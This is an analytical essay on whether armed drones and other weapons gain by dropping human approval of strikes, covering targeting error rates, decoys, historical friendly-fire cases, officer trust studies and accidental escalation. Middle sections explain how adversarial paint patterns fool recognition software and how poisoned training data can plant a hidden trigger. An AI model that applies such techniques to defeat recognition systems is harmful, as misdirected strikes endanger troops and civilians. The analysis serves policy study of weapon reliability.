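Published measurements from real operations are scarce, and they age quickly. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. That software is now at least two years old, so these figures are poor evidence of what current models can do. The same article quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian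 drone developer, who said in March 2026 that automatic targeting caught "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, and it concerns missed targets, not false attacks.

These errors would matter less if the software warned when it was likely to be wrong. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes an experiment in which researchers made images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Neural networks that usually recognised objects about as well as people do identified these images as animals and other things, with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but ARI says today's systems can still be confidently wrong in new environments. A drone that attacks only when its software is "99% sure" is therefore only as safe as that estimate is accurate.

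Testing catches many faults but can miss some that look obvious afterwards. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost the use of their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing had not shown how crossing it would affect the software.

### Boats that stopped in the water

Several recent trials have failed at a more basic level. Reuters reported that in a US Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running software from Anduril failed during another Navy exercise off California that May.

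These boats had trouble moving, stopping and responding to commands, but none chose a wrong target. Such faults would hurt a force that keeps human approval just as badly. They give reason to doubt that the equipment is ready, and they make officers wary of it, but they don't measure what a force loses by removing approval.

However, the exercise in May does show how faults spread. One or two of a dozen crewed boats may break down, but a dozen boats running the same program can all stop at once if they receive the same input that it can't handle.

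### Decoys and painted patterns

Enemies also cause errors on purpose, and decoys are an old way of doing it. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American HIMARS rocket launchers. The Washington Post reported that they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks. People chose those targets from drone images, so human approval doesn't always protect against a good decoy.

Decoys increase the number of false attacks because the software flags them as targets nearly every time. If an army parks three dummies for each real truck and the software can't tell them apart, only one attack in four hits a truck, and the attacker uses four $5,000 drones, or $20,000, for each truck hit. If an operator spots half of the dummies, perhaps because they haven't moved for three days and have no tyre tracks behind them, the cost per truck falls to $12,500. At $500 per dummy, the defender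 spends less on dummies than the attacker wastes on them in both cases, but the difference is smaller when an operator checks the targets.

Burnt-out vehicles act as decoys at no cost to the enemy. A wreck beside a busy road can attract one drone after another unless the software recognises the damage or keeps a record of what it has already hit.

Software can also be fooled by tricks that would not fool a child. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a DARPA project that spent days training a robot's camera to detect Marines walking around. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The software had learned to recognise people walking, and its training had not included tricks like these.

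An enemy with technical skills can deceive recognition software more systematically. The software uses the brightness of each pixel to calculate a score for each kind of object. Someone with a copy of the program can calculate which small changes to the picture would lower the "truck" score the most, then paint those changes on a truck as a pattern. ARI cites an experiment in which strips of tape made software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In war, an enemy may easily get a copy by taking apart crashed drones. Anyone can download the recognition network that Russia's V2U reportedly runs.

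These patterns are less reliable outdoors than in a laboratory because they have to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Paint that works against an ordinary camera may also have no effect on a thermal one. Good camouflage hides a truck from both people and software, but a person looking at a picture of a truck painted with one of these patterns normally still sees a truck. Human approval is therefore much more useful against these patterns than against good camouflage.

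Deception can also make a weapon attack the wrong thing. Scharre uses the term "behavioural hacking" for learning how a system behaves and using that knowledge to trick it. An enemy who knows that a drone attacks columns of three or more trucks could send his trucks one at a time and let buses travel together, so that the drone attacks the buses instead.

### Corrupted data and the retraining race

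Engineers can counter most of these tricks by retraining the software on pictures of them. They collect images of the failures, label each object, train a new version, test it and load it onto the drones. The enemy then looks for a new trick. How much advantage the drones lose depends on how fast each side adapts.

Say that the software hits a proper target on 50% of sorties when it works normally and on 15% while a new trick is fooling it. If the enemy needs 30 days to find each trick and the drones' owner needs 15 days to fix it, the average hit rate is

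(30 × 50% + 15 × 15%) ÷ 45 = 38%

If the fix takes 60 days, the average falls to 27%. A large share of the gain from full autonomy can disappear this way even if no one makes an unusual mistake. In Ukraine, where companies and drone units work closely, a new version can reach the front quickly. A peacetime bureaucracy with formal testing takes longer, and skipping the tests risks loading a new fault onto every drone.

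A force that requires human approval for strikes uses the same software and is vulnerable to the same tricks, but its operators can adapt before engineers update the software. A pilot who hears in the morning that the trucks near a certain bridge are plywood decoys can avoid attacking them that same morning.

Retraining also gives the enemy a chance to teach the software mistakes by slipping false examples into the training data, which specialists call data poisoning. For example, an enemy might arrange for the data to contain many army trucks with a white stripe, all labelled as civilian. The finished software would pass ordinary tests but ignore any truck with a white stripe. ARI warns that neither the software nor its operator could detect this at the time, because the program would be doing what it had learned to do. An operator, if there is one, might still notice that the drone keeps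 flying past trucks. The enemy can also poison the data without spies or hackers when an army trains on battlefield video, by arranging what the cameras record.

### Every copy makes the same mistake

Scharre's main argument about risk is that identical programs make identical mistakes, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misjudge the same thing in the same way on the same day. He allows that an autonomous weapon may be less likely to fail than a person, but his argument doesn't depend on which makes more mistakes.

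If 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of attacking friendly troops on any given day, and their errors are independent, the force suffers an average of one such attack a day. It suffers more than five on fewer than one day in a thousand. If all 100 weapons instead share a flaw that a rare condition triggers on 1% of days, the average is still one attack a day, but all the attacks fall on those days, when every weapon attacks its own side. The chance of at least one such day in a year is 97%.

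An enemy who discovers the condition that triggers the flaw can create it deliberately and repeatedly during an offensive. The 1% figure measures only how often the flaw appears by chance, so it can't predict how often an enemy will exploit it.

Human approval limits the damage from errors because somebody can stop the weapons sooner after the first mistake. Scharre compares three weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A fully autonomous aircraft might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and carry several missiles. If the sensor began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, an officer firing HARMs would see the first one go wrong and stop firing.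 Harpies already in the air might be impossible to recall, though each could destroy only one radar. The aircraft might keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

A force can partly reduce these problems by using several different recognition programs, so that no single trick works on all of its drones, or by limiting each weapon to a short time and a small area. Several programs cost more to develop than one, and the limits give up some of the range and endurance that made autonomy attractive. Human approval isn't a perfect remedy either, because people share information, and bad information can mislead a whole headquarters.

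### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case involves the American Patriot air-defence system, which worked very well by most measures. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had labelled the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide.

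A British military inquiry found several causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending jet could fit it. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

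The Army responded by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take an extra step before anything fired. Ten days after the first accident, another apparent missile showed up on a battery's screens, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready. He meant this as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready, shooting down a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, concluded in a report for CNAS (2017) that the officer either didn't know what his order would do or forgot under pressure.

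The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a campaign during which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,500 for every missile. Patriots also wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one error per 20,000 flights, far better than the 1% in the truck example, but friendly aircraft still made up two of the 11 targets in this count, or 18%. The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and more control by operators.

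The sky over Iraq in 2003 held few civilian aircraft but many friendly ones, which made it a harder place to use autonomous weapons than people often suggest when they call the sky easy because it holds so few objects.

People were at the controls in both accidents. One agreed with the software, and another didn't realise he was letting it fire. The accidents are strong evidence against careless supervision, but weaker evidence on whether a person with enough time and a wider view would have done better, since neither crew had both.

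### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order about seven minutes after the airliner took off. His crew had told him it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

But the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian code. Navy investigators found that the equipment had worked as designed and that the crew had misread it. Their report attributed the mistake to stress, fixation on an attack the crew expected, and "unconscious distortion of data".

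Software that acted on its own measurements would not have mistaken a climb for a dive. It might still have fired, depending on the rules the Navy had given it, and officers who expected an F-14 might have written rules no better than their own judgment. Still, in this case the human decision added the fatal error. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* suggests that people's poor understanding of what the automation could and couldn't do may have contributed to both the Patriot and Aegis accidents.

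People also make such mistakes without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have noticed the contradiction in the reports. He would have welcomed its advice, but he opposes letting it decide.

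### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the US military's preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake.

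The site had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, somebody fenced the school off between 2013 and 2016, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. By 2026, public satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the note was in a system that wasn't connected to the others.

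The role of AI is less clear. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for that day, and that some officers at US Central Command had trusted the recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises this reporting and adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the decision, but this was not an official finding. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and old information.

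So the record was already false when the software received it. The software reportedly passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved the strike. Nobody has published evidence that image recognition mistook the school for a military building. The Pentagon's findings could change this account, but it had not released them by late October.

Minab shows that human approval does not guarantee against targeting errors, though it is not an example of an autonomous weapon going wrong. A fully autonomous missile with the same stored coordinates would also have hit the school. Human approval helps only if the approver has information that the software lacks, or the time to look for it. Semafor points out that reviewers with the old file and no recent picture had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

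Better software might have helped. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its product was at fault. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports, from Bloomberg's investigation, that the company gave Maven new functions after the strike to check old intelligence for inconsistencies. The headline goes well beyond the article's findings, which also blame old intelligence and staff cuts. A program that compares a target's file with last week's satellite picture and warns an officer when they don't match would make strikes more accurate.

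### Where mistakes cost the attacker little

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly say that cases like the *Vincennes* and Minab set a low standard for these weapons to meet. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study from an American military research centre, argued that the dangers people commonly feared from autonomy posed little real risk to civilians or friendly troops, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that has other safeguards. That reasonably described the weapons of the time. The argument is less reassuring for a drone that searches for its own targets after its radio link fails, since the later safeguards can no longer reach it.

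Falling error rates are a better argument for removing human approval. The officer in the truck example wrongly rejected about five of every hundred real targets, and as the software improves, there are fewer false attacks for the officer to prevent in return. If there are N harmless objects for every target, the software wrongly flags 1% of them, or N per 100 targets, and the officer stops 0.9N. If a false attack does c times as much harm as a hit does good, approval is worthwhile when N is greater than about 5.3 ÷ c.

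| Cost of a false attack, compared with the gain from a hit | Harmless objects per target at which approval starts to pay, with 1% false flags | With 0.01% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 53 | 5,300 |
| Equal | 5 | 530 |
| Ten times | 0.5 | 53 |

In many places, the officer's approval is therefore worthwhile with the current software but would be wasteful if the software were a hundred times better. The table also leaves out targets that escape while the officer is deciding or because the link is jammed, and counting those would favour full autonomy further.

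The consequences of a false attack vary even more than the error rate does. On a road that only the enemy's army uses, a false attack may only waste a cheap drone. In a town it may be a massacre that drives away the attacker's allies, and in a tense stand-off it could start a war. A government that doesn't care about civilian deaths will see a larger advantage in removing human approval, until its weapons begin to hit its own troops. In Ukraine, both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles, so software often can't identify which side a truck belongs to from its shape alone.

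Scharre accepted in 2016 that autonomous weapons could probably operate lawfully in limited situations, such as undersea, where there are no civilians. Ramos thinks they may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that more data and computing power won't solve this problem because AI calculates and doesn't judge. That seems too confident. Current models can describe a scene and its context far better than the software of a few years ago, and how often they are wrong matters more to a commander than whether the process counts as judgment.

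His argument is stronger when the enemy is trying to deceive the software. The 0.01% error rate in the table is an average over objects that nobody set up to fool it. An enemy who has taken apart earlier drones and learned what they mistake for a truck can place those objects beside the road, and the relevant error rate is then the rate for those decoys.

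## Whether commanders will use weapons that choose their own targets

A weapon helps an army only if commanders are willing to use it. An estimate of what full autonomy is worth therefore needs one more factor:

realised advantage = technical advantage × share of occasions on which commanders use it

Suppose full autonomy would add 40 hits per 100 sorties under heavy jamming. If commanders allow it on a random quarter of the sorties, the force gets 10 extra hits. If they save it for the drones most likely to lose their radio link, the force might get 30. If they allow it only on short flights, where a cable would have worked just as well, the force might get none.

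A commander who distrusts a drone's software loses little by leaving the autonomous mode off if an officer can still approve strikes by radio. But if the drone has no radio, like the later V2Us, the commander can't use it against moving targets at all. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, an assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that some American projects would be "fielded yet rarely used". It also warned of the opposite mistake, in which eager officers use systems whose faults they don't understand.

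### The Tomahawk, the Harpy and SWORDS

The best historical example of an autonomous weapon that was never used in combat is the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy carried from the 1980s into the 1990s. It could fly about 450 kilometres, far beyond the horizon of the ship that launched it, then search the sea with its own radar and attack a ship it found. At roughly 880 kilometres an hour, a flight to full range took half an hour. A warship moving at 30 knots can cover 28 kilometres in that time, so it might be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres, which could also contain tankers and fishing boats. If the warship had been sighted half an hour before launch, the circle was four times as large.

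The Navy never fired the missile in combat. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre draws on an interview with the naval strategist Bryan McGrath to explain that officers were reluctant to fire an expensive weapon when they couldn't be sure what it would hit. But the Navy had other reasons to retire it, since the Soviet fleet was no longer much of a threat and commanders wanted Tomahawks for attacking targets on land.

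The Navy's later choices fit the explanation that officers wanted more control. According to NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, the Tomahawks that entered service in 2004 have a two-way satellite link that lets an operator send them to a new target in flight. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes a new anti-ship version that adds a ship-finding seeker to a later model in the same line. The Navy returned to the idea of an anti-ship Tomahawk once an officer could redirect the missile in flight, though better seekers and a growing Chinese fleet were also good reasons.

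Israel's radar-hunting Harpy is a less convincing case of a retreat from autonomy. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, followed it with the Harop, which carries a camera and lets an operator choose the target and call off the attack. Azerbaijan used Harops heavily in its 2020 war with Armenia. But customers could have preferred the Harop simply because it can attack more kinds of targets. The Harpy can attack only radars that are switched on, while a Harop operator can also attack trucks, guns and radars that are switched off. The company also kept developing the Harpy, so some customers probably trusted it.

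We learn even less about full autonomy from SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, because a soldier steered each one by remote control and decided on every shot. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, and soldiers reportedly never fired them in combat. In 2008 an Army official mentioned that a gun had moved without a command. The press took this as the reason the robots weren't fired, although the faults had come up in tests before they went to Iraq. SWORDS is still evidence that troops can distrust an armed machine even when a person controls it.

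Commanders have used autonomous weapons in other cases. Navies have used automatic missile defences for decades, and Russian units very probably launched V2U drones that nobody could call back.

### What officers say they trust

Surveys can separate autonomy from other reasons an officer might reject a weapon. The most useful is an experiment in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) on officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. The sample was nearly 100 officers, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024). In October 2023 each officer read nine invented descriptions of an AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including how precise the technology was, how much a person controlled it and how many civilians died. The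 officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the description included | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous operation | 0.59 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| The highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Full autonomy reduced officers' trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, and by 0.12 when the technology carried out strikes. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than shared control, so less automation did not always increase their trust.

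Officers in the study trusted autonomous weapons more than summaries of it suggest. A score of 0.59 is above the midpoint of 0.5, so the average officer leaned slightly towards trusting even a fully autonomous system. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, enough to offset the loss from full autonomy. Civilian deaths had a far larger effect than either, cutting trust by 0.31 when they rose from at most two to the highest number in the experiment.

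If these officers mean what they say, better software should persuade many of them. One wrote that for strike systems with nobody to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". A system that meets this standard can still make more false attacks than real ones where targets are rare.

Knowing that China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no measurable difference to trust. This weakens the argument that officers will accept autonomous weapons because their rivals have them. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1. Lushenko also found weaker evidence that officers who wanted congressional approval trusted AI more once that approval was in place, and suggests that it may protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

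Commanders may be cautious about using weapons that choose their own targets because they could be blamed for the results. When Ramos authorised the fire that wounded two of his own Rangers in Afghanistan, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon may have to take responsibility for an attack on a target he never saw.

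Younger people seem less worried. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 American students training to become officers. They trusted AI weapons more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly when the weapons contributed a lot to the mission. Neither group was a representative sample of the US military, and both judged imaginary weapons from short descriptions.

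Officers can also approve AI weapons they don't trust, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. An officer under orders, or about to lose a position, may release a weapon he would have scored 0.4 in a survey. These experiments therefore can't supply the number the formula needs, which is the share of occasions on which commanders would use the weapons, but they do help to show what would raise or lower it.

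### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when distrust leads an operator to reject a machine's correct advice, and automation bias when an operator accepts its wrong advice. Algorithm aversion reduces the value of full autonomy, because commanders who distrust an autonomous weapon leave it unused. Automation bias increases that value. If operators accept whatever the software shows them, their approval takes time but prevents few mistakes, so a force gives up little by dropping the approval step.

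The same army can trust autonomous targeting too little at one level of command and too much at another. A general may forbid the autonomous mode while tired lieutenants approve every target that appears on their screens.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer.

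People who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also affected people's choices.

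The newest military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9%, but those totals include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and the public about 18%.

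Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. The figure is probably far too high. Each cadet did five easy trials, and an AI gave advice in about four out of nine of these, or about 524 trials across all 236 cadets. The percentage is based on 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of those with advice, even ones in which the cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. A cadet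 who kept the right answer would count as having rejected good advice. The researchers say that their measure can't fully separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

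Other research suggests that reliability is a cause of both errors. People quickly distrust a system after seeing it fail, even if it normally works well, according to work that Horowitz and Kahn cite. But a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the software therefore makes commanders more willing to use it and operators less careful in checking it, and both effects strengthen the case for full autonomy.

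### Ukrainian practice and the Carnegie barriers

Ukraine has better reasons than most countries to hand decisions to machines, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and its military wants to take them out of direct combat. Yet CSIS reported in March 2025 that people still made the decisions to attack, and that operators could override the software. Even in the long term, the Ukrainian military plans to leave those decisions to people while automating as much else as possible. Keeping people in control was a practice rather than a legal rule, since Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon.

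In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled the machines remotely. Ukraine's planners say they want this combination of assaults without soldiers and decisions made by people.

Ukraine also kept investing in operators. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, says armies haven't adopted fully autonomous systems at scale because people still outperform them. The large-scale use of Hornets in 2026 makes this claim harder to judge, because nobody has published how often those drones choose their own targets.

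The Carnegie report lists eight barriers to the spread of AI in the American military, using autonomous drones as its main example. Most of them would also slow a force that kept human approval, so they don't reduce the marginal advantage of removing it. The last column of this table is an assessment of how much removing approval changes each barrier.

| Barrier | Example | Effect of removing human approval |
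|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers that the best software needs | Worse, because nobody corrects the software |
| Cultural inertia | Helicopter units treated drones as assistants | Probably somewhat worse |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones and delivered hundreds on time | Little change |
| Political obstacles | Disputes in Congress, and public unease about lethal AI | Worse |
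| Industrial challenges | Many drones depend on Chinese motors and batteries | No change |
| Testing requirements | Officials need proof that a drone is safe near friendly troops | Worse, because the software has to be safe by itself |
| Integration | Units need training, radio frequencies and room in the air | Mixed, with fewer radio links but more need for trust |
| Oversight | Crews have to wait for permission to fire | Much less delay |

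Human oversight can delay attacks considerably. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, because the rules there were more restrictive. A government can therefore cut most of that delay by letting a junior officer approve attacks, without letting a machine choose the targets.

Distrust of a new system often has little to do with autonomy. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which people flew by remote control. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that an Apache could. Units began leaving it behind on combat deployments because they had better equipment, but the Army didn't end the programme until 2025. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the programme. Headquarters could have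 counted those drones as part of the force for years while crews avoided using them.

Steckler also describes a warship captain who, during the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, delayed installing an AI-based software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. The defence official who told Steckler this didn't say what the software did, so it may have had nothing to do with choosing targets. The captain's choice was still reasonable, because he knew how the old software behaved, and a surprise in the new one could have led to the loss of his ship.

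Testing is the obvious way to reassure such a captain. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts to its independent testing office of nearly 74% in staff and 80% in budget. Given how the West Point cadets responded to evidence of testing, the cuts may make officers slower to rely on new weapons, even though the Pentagon wants to field them faster.

### Anthropic's refusal

A system's maker can also distrust it. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept all lawful uses of Claude. The company kept its restriction on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

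The company objected on grounds of reliability. Dario Amodei said that letting today's models choose and attack targets on their own would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, said fully autonomous ones might one day be essential for defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. The objection could therefore no longer apply as the technology improves.

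The Pentagon's main answer was that the law and military policy already govern the use of force, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Sean Parnell, a spokesman, also said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael's hypersonic-missile example came closer to answering Anthropic's objection, but it doesn't apply to a drone looking for trucks near a village.

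The Pentagon's answer is about who should decide how to use a weapon, so it doesn't address Anthropic's claim about reliability. A government can believe that elected officials, not companies, should make that decision and still conclude that this weapon isn't ready.

Meanwhile, the military was benefiting greatly from Claude with people approving the strikes. According to Steckler, Claude was the language model behind the fivefold gain in Maven's targeting speed. The Pentagon may also lose little from the refusal. OpenAI reached an agreement with it almost immediately. Models as large as Claude are also too slow and use too much power to run on a cheap drone, which uses small recognition programs that many firms can build.

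### Whether distrust will last

Commanders who are reluctant to use a new weapon can change their minds in wartime. Senior Ukrainian commanders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because the drones seemed too crude. But soldiers at the front wanted them and Russia gained ground with them, so the commanders relented. Ukraine also cut the time for testing and approving a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it".

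That attitude works for a $500 drone that misses, but it is less reassuring for a drone that attacks the soldier's own side, because he may not learn of the fault until after the attack.

Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to lower most of the eight barriers, but not all. If such a war led commanders to use autonomous weapons on 80% of occasions instead of 10%, the realised advantage would grow eightfold with no change in the software. Officers' reluctance in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to what they would do if they were losing. Jamming would add to the pressure to use these weapons. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), a report from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. The report treats building troops' trust as a separate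 task from acquiring the AI.

Ukraine is the main evidence against the idea that necessity soon makes armies stop requiring human approval for attacks. After three years of fighting for survival, it still kept people in charge of them. But in early 2025 its software was too weak to replace those people, so keeping them had not yet put it at much of a disadvantage.

Familiarity will probably also reduce distrust, sometimes too much. According to CSIS, Ukrainian soldiers can now learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in between half an hour and a day. As a result, many people use the technology with only a little knowledge of it, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found the most over-reliance. Accidents can increase distrust, as one did in 2003, when the US Army put its Patriot launchers on standby.

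Money and new organisations will spread that familiarity. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request sought more than $50 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, up from a few hundred million dollars the year before. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hegseth announced a command under a four-star officer, with new career paths for specialists in robotics. Its planners want to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command begin work by 1 October 2027. Setting it up fully requires legislation, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate some powers if Congress doesn't act.

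Such a command could change attitudes by giving ambitious officers a reason to promote drones. Army aviators treated the Shadow drone as an accessory partly because they had built their careers on helicopters.

But "autonomous" in the names of these bodies refers mostly to machines without crews. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo that gives the command's approved mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The command could buy a million drones, lose them cheaply and replace them quickly while an officer approved every strike. The Pentagon directive that contains the rules on human judgment is under revision, but a looser directive would still leave each commander to decide whether to switch on the autonomous mode.

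## How two automated forces could escalate by accident

If each side's weapons react automatically to the other's, an error on one side can set off both, so a commander who switches on an autonomous mode has to consider the enemy's software as well as his own. The result could be a flash war, a rapid escalation that nobody intended. Scharre used the term in his 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, *A Million Mistakes a Second*, and warned in the extract that CNAS published that accidents "could cause conflicts to spiral out of control".

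### From a flash of sunlight to a battle

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a severe crisis in which two countries keep swarms of armed drones close to each other. The software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because drones that wait may not survive. With some invented details, their scenario might run like this:

1. Low sun flashes off a wave, and one drone's software classifies the flash as the flame of a rocket.
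2. Within a second, the software fires at the nearest enemy drone.
3. The enemy's software detects an attack and fires at three drones.
4. The first side's software detects an attack too, and fires at the ship that launched the enemy drones.
5. A minute later, officers on both sides look at their screens. Each group has a recording of the other side attacking.

The only error was misreading the flash of sunlight. After that, the software on both sides correctly detected attacks, so more accurate recognition would make the spiral less likely to start but wouldn't stop it once it had started.

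Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test for such interactions in advance. Each country can test its own software, but it doesn't have the enemy's to test it against. They point out that interacting programs already get out of control in civilian life. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million, with no buyers, after two sellers' pricing programs had reacted to each other for weeks.

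### Faulty reactions and frightened leaders

Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, worries mostly about what happens once autonomous weapons react to each other. Altmann and Sauer also fear deliberate attacks, because cheap swarms that are hard to defend against would give an advantage to whoever struck first. They conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons, and both belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of military robots.

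Michael Horowitz, who helped run the aircraft-recognition experiment on automation bias, discusses similar issues in "When Speed Kills" (2019), but he separates two properties of autonomous weapons. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises these as faster operation and less human control over battlefield choices. A weapon can have either without much of the other. For example, a person may approve the launch of a very fast missile, while a slow underwater drone may choose its own targets.

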